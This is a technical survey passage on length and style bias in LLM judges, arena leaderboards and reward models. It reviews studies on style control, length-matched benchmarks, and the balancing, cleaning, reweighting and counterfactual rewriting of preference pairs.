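On Chatbot Arena, a user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into scores. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran the site, introduced a version with extra terms:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma^\top z\big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' scores, $z$ contains the style differences between the two answers, and $\gamma$ contains their weights. The style features are length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. Each difference is divided by the two answers' total, so lengths of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02, while 40 and 20 give 0.33, before a further normalization. All models share one $\gamma$, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model.

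Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If the normalized features are in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. The changes in overall rank in August 2024 were considerable for some models:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
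|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The weight on lists was 0.111 when the fit left out length, so most of the apparent effect of lists was shared with length. The weight on length could likewise include the effect of completeness, which has no term in the regression. LMSYS conceded this, noting that written-out reasoning, for example, may make an answer both longer and better. It planned randomized trials to separate the effects.

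Both corrections are still in use. *PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic dataset for tuning models, reports both raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates. The voting site, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji counts and sentiment to the style-control features, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control for a competing leaderboard.

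According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so the operators made the standard Bradley-Terry score the default for search in August 2025. In May 2026 they added terms for two other biases in a new stream of votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier turns.

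### Splitting the win rate into desirability and information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length is only the surface of what judges reward. They assume that the quality a judge $e$ sees in a response $z$ to an instruction $x$ has two parts:

$$Q_e(z\mid x)\propto D_e(z\mid x)+H_e(z\mid x)$$

Desirability, $D$, covers correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity, and by definition does not depend on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the response, measured by conditional entropy, and it grows with length.

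They tested desirability and information separately, mostly with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. To vary desirability, they prompted for answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of loosely related detail, while keeping measured information close to that of ordinary answers. All of these lost to the ordinary answers more often than they won. An ordinary answer pasted three times in a row also lost more often than it won, which is good evidence that this judge did not simply prefer longer answers. To vary information, they asked for concise or detailed answers with no instruction about desirability. Detailed answers won most often and concise ones least.

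These experiments support the claim that both parts matter, but don't show that their effects are additive or that the parts are independent. When GPT-4 wrote 600 to 800 words, it beat its ordinary answers 71.2% of the time, but at 800 to 1,000 words the figure dropped to 67.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to lower desirability in overlong answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that desirability does not depend on length.

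Their alternative to regression is to compare answers of similar length in the first place. For their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote reference answers in five bands of 200 words each, and the judge compares the tested answer with the reference from its own band. Twenty-five people with experience of language models then judged the same comparisons. The table gives win rates for GPT-4 under three prompts, the last of which asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers:

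| Prompt | People, usual reference | Judge, usual reference | Length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality-enhancing | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude from the 24-point gap for concise answers that the length-controlled win rate disagrees badly with human judgments. That comparison is not quite fair, because the length-controlled rate estimates the result at equal length, while the human votes compared answers of unequal length, so the two should differ. Votes on length-matched answers are a better basis for comparison. Against them, the gap for concise answers is under six points for GPT-4, but still 18 points for Llama 3 70B and 22 for Qwen1.5 72B, so the length-controlled rate was too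 high for concise answers from those two models. It was also nine points too low for the quality-enhancing prompt with both GPT-4 and Llama, where people still preferred the fuller answers at matched length.

Length matching can also show how much of a gain from tuning depends on longer output. DPO made the answers of TÜLU 2, a family of open models, 39% to 45% longer. It raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by 4.7 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. On the length-matched AdapAlpaca, the gains were 3.2 and 7.0 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on a mismatch in length.

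Other papers match lengths more strictly. *reWordBench* (2025) checked an improved reward model on pairs of outputs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The improved model still won 52% to 58% of comparisons, but only 100 to 250 pairs per setting met the limit. *SERL* (2025) trains a model on its own comparisons of its answers and counts only pairs of similar length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that matching has a drawback, because forcing an answer into a given length can change its quality.

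### Padding and completeness in newer judges

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests padding separately from completeness. Some pairs compare a response with a version expanded with filler, and others compare a complete response with a truncated one. On the filler pairs, the Pro, Flash and Llama judges preferred the longer version, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04 and Claude leaned towards the shorter version at −0.12, so a correction that assumes all judges favour length would be wrong for some of them. On the truncation pairs, every judge did well, with accuracies from 0.88 to 1.00.

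Other studies disagree about how much bias remains. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), all five LLM judges from 2026 still showed verbosity bias, although their position bias had almost disappeared. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, but cautions that this result rests on one rubric and one fixed measure of length difference. The studies define the bias differently, and neither establishes how large it is on other tasks. Agreement with people doesn't establish whether a judge is biased either. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), LLM evaluators departed from human preferences most on length and vagueness.

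Reward models also need to be checked for length bias. *PIKA* had one choose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. It picked the longest response 30.8% of the time, while chance alone would give 20%. *PIKA* presents this result as a sign that length is not the dominant factor, which may be so. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that several reward models trained to have no length bias had slightly overcorrected on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark.

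### What a corrected score leaves unchanged

A regression that controls for length can remove credit for useful content. Suppose a model answers half the instructions at the baseline's length and wins 50% of them. On the other half, it adds a worked example that the user needed, which makes its answers longer, and it wins 70%. Its raw win rate is 60%. Because the answers are longer in exactly the cases where they are better, the length term can account for the whole gain, and the length-controlled win rate comes out near 50% (ignoring the instruction term and the small penalty on $\phi$). If the extra text had been padding that fooled the judge, the lengths and verdicts could have been the same, and so would the correction. More votes of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases.

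Even a perfect correction would change only the models' scores, not the votes, so a reward model trained on raw Arena votes would still learn from data in which the chosen answers are about 20% longer. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a likely example of a mismatch between uncorrected labels and a length-corrected benchmark. A model tuned with DPO on preference pairs labeled by GPT-4o gave answers about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained with a simpler rule, which preferred the response from the larger of two models. The first model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score was also unexpectedly low. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that GPT-4o's preference for length entered the labels and that the benchmark then penalized the model for its longer answers.

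## Balancing, removing and relabelling pairs

If length bias comes from the labels, the easiest remedy is to clean the existing pairs. Developers can balance the lengths, remove suspect pairs, swap the chosen and rejected responses, or change how much each pair counts in training. The earliest substantial test of cleaning for length is a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues. Its three datasets have a length agreement of 55.7% (WebGPT), 59.6% (StackExchange) and 63.1% (RLCD).

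### A reward that counts only tokens

Singhal and colleagues had already traced much of the reward gained from PPO to longer outputs. They then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that ignores what a response means:

$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The reward rises linearly to 1 at a target length $L$ and falls beyond it. For WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so any 78-token response scored 0.5. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared the resulting policies with the model before PPO. The table gives win rates over 500 prompts, with average output length in tokens in brackets.

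| Policy | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses, no PPO | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The learned reward and the token counter differ by at most two points, which is within the noise for 500 prompts. The last two rows don't fit the explanation that the annotators simply liked long answers. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses gave longer answers than the length-only policy but a lower win rate. Dropping the KL penalty for drifting from the reference model also gave longer answers and a lower win rate on both WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach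 the target length by describing more. The experiment mostly shows that the learned reward models added little to what a length target and the KL penalty could already achieve.

The researchers next tried to limit length within PPO. They tripled the KL penalty, left out long outputs, subtracted a length penalty from the reward, and rescaled the rewards. Several runs failed to converge. In the others, responses were still longer than before tuning, and the reward was lower than with standard PPO. Tripling the KL penalty on WebGPT, for example, cut the average output from 230 tokens to 120, but the policy won only 45% of comparisons with standard PPO. Length accounted for a similar share of the gains whatever they changed, so the researchers turned to the reward model and its data.

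### Balancing by length difference

Their balancing method sorts pairs into bins 10 tokens wide by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses. It then compares each bin with its mirror image, such as "chosen response 20 tokens longer" with "chosen response 20 tokens shorter", and discards random pairs from the larger one until the two match. Here is an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs with a length agreement of 60%:

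| Difference in tokens | Chosen is longer | Chosen is shorter | Kept on each side | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 11–20 | 130 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| 21–30 | 120 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 31–40 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 41–50 | 140 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 400 | 200 |

The bins matter because chosen responses can be longer on average even when length agreement is 50% overall, if the longer response wins mostly where the gap in length is large. After balancing by bins, the longer response wins half the time at every size of gap, so the difference in length no longer predicts the winner. With a length agreement of $a$ above 50%, balancing discards at least a share $2a-1$ of the pairs, which is 11% for WebGPT, 19% for StackExchange and 26% for RLCD.

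Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on the balanced data. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs, and the correlation between score and length among eight responses to the same prompt:

| Training data | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | StackExchange accuracy | StackExchange correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70.0% | 0.55 | 80.0% | 0.67 |
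| Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length, but the balanced model learned almost nothing. Its accuracy of 52.6% on about 1,600 test pairs is only two standard errors above chance, and a model that has learned so little would not favor longer or shorter answers strongly anyway. The StackExchange result is more encouraging, since the balanced model was still well above chance.

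The fall in accuracy somewhat overstates how much worse the models became at judging content. If the held-out pairs have the same imbalance as the full dataset, always picking the longer response gets 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of them right, so a model loses some accuracy just by no longer using length. The two slightly negative correlations could be due to chance or to mild overcorrection, which is a risk of equalizing lengths when longer answers are better on average.

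The RLCD result is puzzling because length no longer predicted the label in the balanced data, yet the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The reward model must have acquired its preference for length some other way. It may have learned to reward concrete detail, which separates RLCD's helpful answers from its deliberately unhelpful ones even at equal length, and longer outputs in the test may contain more detail. RLCD responses average only 45 tokens, so a few more words can easily add something useful. Alternatively, training may favour length even when the labels don't. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

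Singhal and colleagues also tuned policies with the balanced reward models. On StackExchange, the average output fell to 148 tokens, compared with 203 before tuning and 257 after standard PPO, and the simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers to those of standard PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, the average output was 82 tokens, compared with 94 after standard PPO, but the annotators preferred the shorter answers only 44% of the time. The study gives no policy result for balancing on WebGPT.

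The StackExchange figure is the study's best evidence for cleaning, because annotators with a length bias should have preferred the longer answers. However, the researchers capped outputs at 256 tokens, and the standard PPO policy averaged 257, so most of its answers were probably cut off at the limit. Some of the 57% may therefore come from finished answers beating unfinished ones.

### Confident predictions follow length

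To find out why length bias survived balancing, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for five passes over each dataset. After each of the last four passes, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score. They call the average of these differences the model's confidence on a pair. It was close to zero for most pairs, which means the model never learned to tell the two responses apart.

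They then grouped the pairs by confidence and found that length agreement rose steadily with it. The chosen response was usually the longer one in pairs the model got confidently right, and usually the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong because it favored the longer response. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT, where length also accounted for most of the reward gain.

Singhal and colleagues infer that reward models may rely too much on a small set of easy pairs that length alone can sort. But the same pattern would appear if the model had learned a length bias from all the pairs, since any model that relies on length is most confident where the lengths differ most. The truncation experiment in the last row of the table is a better test. The researchers dropped about half of each dataset and trained on the remaining low-confidence pairs. If the easy pairs were the main source of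 the bias, the correlation with length should have fallen sharply. It fell on StackExchange, along with accuracy, but on WebGPT it went only from 0.72 to 0.67. The tuned policies were no better than standard PPO, winning 44% of comparisons with it on WebGPT and StackExchange and tying on RLCD.

(The study also tried adding mismatched pairs of prompts and responses, which is a way of extending the data rather than cleaning it.)

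A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than one with 7 billion, so a modest increase in size did not solve the problem. A reward model trained on harmlessness labels had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not lengthen responses. The shorter answer is often the harmless one because it may be a refusal. The direction of the bias therefore depends on what the labels reward, which is consistent with the data-centric view.

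All of these experiments used models from 2023, so the percentages are not good estimates for current systems. The more lasting finding is that balancing length worked well on one dataset, badly on another and hardly at all on a third. Later methods are designed to change pairs more selectively.

### Tracing a bias to individual pairs

Balancing discards pairs at random within a bin, so it treats a long answer that won on its merits the same as one that won by padding. An influence function tries to separate them by estimating how a small increase in one pair's weight would change the model's loss on a validation set. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, define the influence of training pair $d_i$ as

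$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{val}}(d_i)=-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(D_{\mathrm{val}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(d_i)$$

Here $\nabla_\theta\ell(d_i)$ is the gradient of the loss on pair $d_i$, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(D_{\mathrm{val}})$ is the gradient of the validation loss. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(d_i)$ is the direction in which the model's parameters would move if the pair had slightly more weight in training. Multiplying it by the validation gradient gives the resulting change in validation loss. A positive value means that the pair is harmful, because giving it more weight would raise the validation loss.

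The reward model with a single length weight makes a convenient example. It had 100 training pairs, the longer response won 60 of them, and the fitted weight was 0.41. Suppose the validation set consists of pairs in which the shorter response is better. At the fitted weight, the gradient is −0.4 for a training pair that the longer response won, 0.6 for one that the shorter response won, and 0.6 for each validation pair. The second derivative is 0.24. The influences are then

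$$-0.6\times\tfrac{1}{0.24}\times(-0.4)=+1.0\qquad\text{and}\qquad -0.6\times\tfrac{1}{0.24}\times 0.6=-1.5$$

so pairs won by the longer response are harmful and pairs won by the shorter one are helpful. This toy model sees nothing but length, so it gives every pair won by the longer response the same score, whether or not that response deserved to win. A real reward model's gradients depend on the whole text, so they at least offer a chance of telling such cases apart.

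The validation set determines which training pairs count as harmful. To look for length bias, Min and colleagues built a validation set of 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response is both helpful and short. They took 15,000 training pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, a 2022 dataset of human comparisons, and flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response was the chosen one. They then trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B and ranked the training pairs by influence.

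The ranking had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.80, meaning a randomly picked flipped pair ranked above a randomly picked untouched pair 80% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and other scoring methods, such as distance from the validation examples, reached about 60%. At the same false-alarm rate, the method also caught more flipped pairs than GPT-4o (by 5.3%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (by 25.6%). As few as 50 validation pairs were enough for accurate detection, but they had to resemble the training data. The AUC dropped to 0.62 when the validation pairs came from another dataset, HelpSteer2.

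This test is easier than it looks because the chosen response is longer in every flipped pair. A rule that flags every pair with a longer chosen response would therefore catch all the flipped ones. If the original labels had no length imbalance, the rule would also flag a little over half of the untouched pairs, for an AUC of about 0.73. That rule is the natural benchmark for 0.80, but the main comparisons don't include it.

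The flipped pairs were also rare (984 of 15,000), so even a good ranking produces many false alarms. With an AUC of 0.80, a threshold that catches 80% of the flipped pairs could plausibly also flag 35% of the other 14,016. Of the roughly 5,700 pairs flagged, only about 790, or 14%, would be flipped.

The check on the original labels is more persuasive, because nobody had planted anything in them. Min and colleagues took the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence and 100 random pairs, and had people judge them again:

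| Pairs | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method clearly concentrates doubtful labels, but a preference for length may not have caused all 47 mistakes, since survey participants judged only which response was better. Flipping all 100 flagged labels would correct 47 and spoil 38, a net gain of nine. Removing the pairs would lose 38 good labels, which hardly matters in a large dataset.

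### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li compared removing pairs with flipping their labels on a larger scale. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, applies 13 cleaning methods to Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, which range from about 8,700 to 160,800 training pairs. They tuned Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and compared it with the same model tuned on the original data.

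Eight of the methods look for wrong labels, and they find them in one of three ways:

- With the **reward gap**, researchers train eight reward models on the dataset itself, each from a different random seed. They average the models' score differences, chosen minus rejected, and flag the pairs with the smallest (most negative) averages. They choose the share to flag, from 10% to 40%.
- With **committee voting**, six public reward models score both responses. A model votes against the label if it scores the rejected response higher. One version flags a pair if more than half of the models vote against it, the other only if all six do.
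- With an **LLM judge**, GPT-4o scores both responses from 1 to 10, and a higher score for the rejected response counts as a flag.

Each of these has a version that removes flagged pairs and one that flips their labels. The other five methods use rules about the text, such as keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts. The table gives the average score that a separate reward model assigned to the tuned policies' responses:

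| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
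| LLM judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| LLM judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Removing did better than flipping in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons, counting those for one rule-based method that also comes in both versions.

Yeh and Li's explanation is that flipping a label helps only if the annotator picked the worse response, and no label helps if both responses are harmful or the prompt is useless. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found many poor prompts, including bare greetings, vague questions and requests to describe products without any product data. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so flipping made them wrong. The committee was also better than the single judge, GPT-4o, at removing pairs with two bad responses. GPT-4o has to choose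 one of them, so it agrees with the label about half the time and the pair stays in the data, whereas a split committee is more likely to get it removed.

Removing pairs by majority vote raised the average reward fairly consistently compared with the uncleaned data, in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and tuning algorithm and in 15 of 20 combinations of dataset and base model.

Some of Yeh and Li's results look unstable. A majority vote removes every pair that a unanimous vote does, so unanimous removal is a more cautious version of the same cleaning. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, unanimous removal cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while majority removal raised it to 8.48. Data quality alone is unlikely to explain this difference, which suggests that single training runs vary a good deal. Yeh and Li's second measure, the share of comparisons in which the new policy wins or ties, is also hard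 to interpret because ties count as successes. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored above 50% on this measure, but only three raised the average reward.

PrefCleanBench's main limitation for studying length bias is that it doesn't measure response length. It reports win-tie rates and average rewards, so a cleaning method could improve its results by making policies wordier, and the benchmark wouldn't show it. This is more of a concern because the GPT-4o judge's instructions include "depth" and "level of detail" among the criteria. Yeh and Li used the same instructions to flag pairs and to compare the finished policies.

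### When the flagging models favour length

A model biased towards longer responses is more likely to contradict a correct label when the chosen response is the shorter one. Using the model to clean the dataset tends to remove these correctly labelled pairs, which can leave the dataset more biased towards length than before.

At least four of the six committee members in PrefCleanBench have this problem. The evidence comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. On its Easy split, the right answer has the richer style, on Normal the styles match, and on Hard the wrong answer has the richer style. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reproduce these accuracies:

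| Committee member | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 92.4% | 75.2% | 45.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% |

Two of them do worse than guessing when the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted. Voting reduces errors that differ between models, but it can't cancel a bias that most of them share.

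Suppose the longer response is chosen in 600 of 1,000 correctly labelled pairs. A model with the error rates in the first row would wrongly flag 8% of those 600 pairs and 46% of the 400 where the chosen response is shorter. Removing the flagged pairs would leave 552 and 216, which raises the length agreement from 60% to 72%. Flipping their labels instead would make the longer response the chosen one in 552 + 184 = 736 pairs, or 74%. The real effect is probably smaller, because ordinary pairs differ less in style than the ones in RM-Bench, and often more in quality, but it should go in the same direction.

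The same objection applies to the reward gap. The method trains reward models on the dataset it is meant to clean, so they learn any length bias in it. It then flags the pairs where their scores most strongly contradict the label. Singhal and colleagues found that in the overwhelming majority of such pairs, the model scored the longer response higher and the annotators had chosen the shorter one. Some of these labels will be mistakes, but others are the best evidence in the dataset that a short answer can be preferred to a longer one.

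Yeh and Li acknowledge that automated cleaning can introduce biases, but they did not test whether it adds to length bias. This would be easy to check by comparing how often the labels favour the longer response before and after cleaning. If the rate rises, either the original labels were wrong more often where the shorter response won, or the cleaning has added to the bias. People would have to read a sample of the removed pairs to find out which. Influence scores computed against a set of concise answers carry the opposite risk, because they may flag pairs in which the longer answer deserved to win.

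### Reweighting pairs by their effect on a benchmark

Removing a pair is the same as setting its weight to 0, and flipping its label is roughly like setting it to −1. Wang and colleagues also use the values in between. They compute a weight for each pair from its measured effect on length and formatting bias, then retrain the reward model on the weighted data.

They began with a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and trained on 74,508 pairs from Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public mixture of preference data. Its RM-Bench accuracy was 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard. To find the pairs responsible for the gap, they sampled many slightly different versions of the model's parameters, all near the trained ones and all fitting the data about as well. For each version, they recorded the loss on every training pair and on each RM-Bench split. The susceptibility of a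 split's loss $\phi$ to pair $j$ is

$$\hat\chi_j(\phi)=-\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_j-L_n\big]$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair and $L_n$ the average training loss. If the versions that fit a pair unusually well also do well on Hard, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility negative. In that case, giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. This is the same quantity that an influence function estimates, but it comes from random variation among nearby models and needs no matrix of second derivatives.

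The researchers next set a target for how the losses should change. Their simplest target, written $d\mu=(2,-1,-2)$, raises the Easy loss and lowers the Normal and Hard losses. Raising the Easy loss is deliberate, because a model that stops using style should lose the points that style was earning it. The weight of pair $j$ is

$$\rho_j=1+\alpha\,\big(\hat\chi^{\dagger}d\mu\big)_j$$

where $\hat\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities. It finds the smallest overall change in weights that should move the losses in the target direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Pairs with no bearing on the target keep a weight of 1. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those the researchers swapped the labels and used the absolute value.

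A finer target set separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Simple target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Finer target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

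With the simple target, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so the model relied less on style but was no better at judging content. The effect varied widely by subject. Almost no gap remained on chat prompts (65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard), while the gap on code did not change.

RM-Bench varies length and formatting together, but the simple target seems to have worked mainly through length. The weights tended to be lower where the chosen response had more words than the rejected one (a correlation of −0.23). They were also slightly lower where the chosen response had more headers or lists, but that association almost disappeared among pairs of similar length. Still, length wasn't the only factor. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the pairs by length alone, the model overcorrected, with higher accuracy on Hard than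 on Easy, and its RewardBench 2 score fell much more.

The simple target also did some harm. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, which a model should answer. On the Easy version of these, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers suspected the cause was how the method had handled 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The chosen response in these pairs was at least twice as long, and the method had cut their average weight to 0.27 and swapped the labels of more than a quarter. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the drop in accuracy shrank from 44 points to 13, and the improvement on Hard remained. The model had been learning from these pairs not to refuse harmless requests, and the method had treated much of that preference for answering as a preference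 for length.

The finer target avoided most of this damage but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. It also reduced the average weight of a group of pairs in which an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen response and a raw base model wrote the rejected one. The labels on these pairs look sound, and the pairs mostly helped on all the splits, though more on Easy than on Hard.

The 14.2-point gain on Hard should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, though they consulted it when choosing their settings. The method also needs a lot of compute, with about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors spent estimating the susceptibilities. The weights can be partly reused for other models. Those computed for the 9-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points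 in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 points in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues did not tune a policy with any of these reward models, so it isn't known whether the policy's answers would have become shorter.

### Curation at scale

Larger developers also select pairs from very big pools. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduces 40 million preference pairs, of which 26 million passed a two-stage curation. People supervised label quality, and LLM judges, guided by their work, extended the process to the full pool. The paper claims the resulting reward models resist style biases, but its summary of the pipeline doesn't name length as a criterion. Wang and colleagues cite the project as an example of curation that discards pairs showing unwanted biases, but they don't single out length either.

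On RM-Bench, the largest Llama model in the series, with 8 billion parameters, scores 97.0% on Easy and 86.5% on Hard, a gap of about 11 points. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 90.3% and 54.8%, a gap of about 36 points. Both come from the same curation effort, so clean data alone did not determine how much a model relied on style. Smaller models may rely on style more because they are worse at measuring quality.

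## Adding pairs that separate length from quality

Balancing RLCD by length discards at least a quarter of its pairs, along with the information they held about which answer was better. Cleaning also can't add comparisons that a dataset lacks. People and models seldom write the same answer at two lengths, so ordinary pairs nearly always differ in content as well as length. Some researchers who blame the data for length bias therefore prefer to add counterfactual pairs, which they make by rewriting a response to change one feature, such as length, while keeping the rest as constant as they can.

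### Pairs made by shuffling

Random pairing, which Singhal and colleagues tried in their 2023 study, adds pairs without rewriting any responses. It takes the rejected response to a prompt and labels it the winner over a chosen response to a different prompt. The label is nearly always right, however well written the loser is, because the winner at least addresses the prompt.

These pairs also counteract the length bias. In WebGPT, StackExchange and RLCD, the longer response is chosen more often than not, so a winner taken from the rejected responses will tend to be shorter than a loser taken from the chosen ones. If chosen responses are 20 words longer than rejected ones on average, the winners of the added pairs are 20 words shorter than the losers on average. Adding one such pair for every original pair brings the overall mean length difference to zero without removing any pairs. However,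 the added pairs are easy. A reward model that has learned to recognize off-topic answers already fits them, so they contribute little to later updates. They also contain no comparisons between two relevant answers of different lengths.

RRM, a 2025 method by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, adds neutral pairs. According to *Selective Tie Learning* by Moya and colleagues, RRM takes two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. Neither answers that prompt, so neither should score higher for being longer or more polished. Developers can build these pairs without knowing which spurious feature to look for. But the two responses usually differ in content too. If one is careful and the other careless, a model trained to score them equally may learn to give less weight to care as well as to length.

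### Rewriting twice to isolate a feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used rewriting to measure and reduce bias related to length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too much with the user) and vagueness.

For length, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to be longer, with an instruction to change nothing else, and rewrote the longer version to be shorter again. This procedure, called RATE, compares the two rewritten versions and leaves out the original answer. A language model that rewrites a text also smooths its grammar and shifts its tone, so in a simpler design where only the longer version is rewritten, a reward model might prefer it for those changes rather than for its length.

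Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Paid participants did this for four of the features, while the researchers themselves judged vagueness, which involved technical questions. Two measures compare the models with these verdicts:

$$\mathrm{Skew}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0],\qquad \mathrm{Miscal}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0]-h_i\,\big|$$

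Here $\Delta s_i$ is the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version, and $h_i$ is 1 if most judges preferred the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise. Skew is how often the model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often the model disagrees with the majority of judges. A model can have the same skew as the judges and still be miscalibrated. If the model scores the longer version higher in one half of the pairs and most judges prefer it only in the other half, both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100%.

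The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people preferred it 33.7% of the time. Across all five features, models and people disagreed on 39.4% of pairs.

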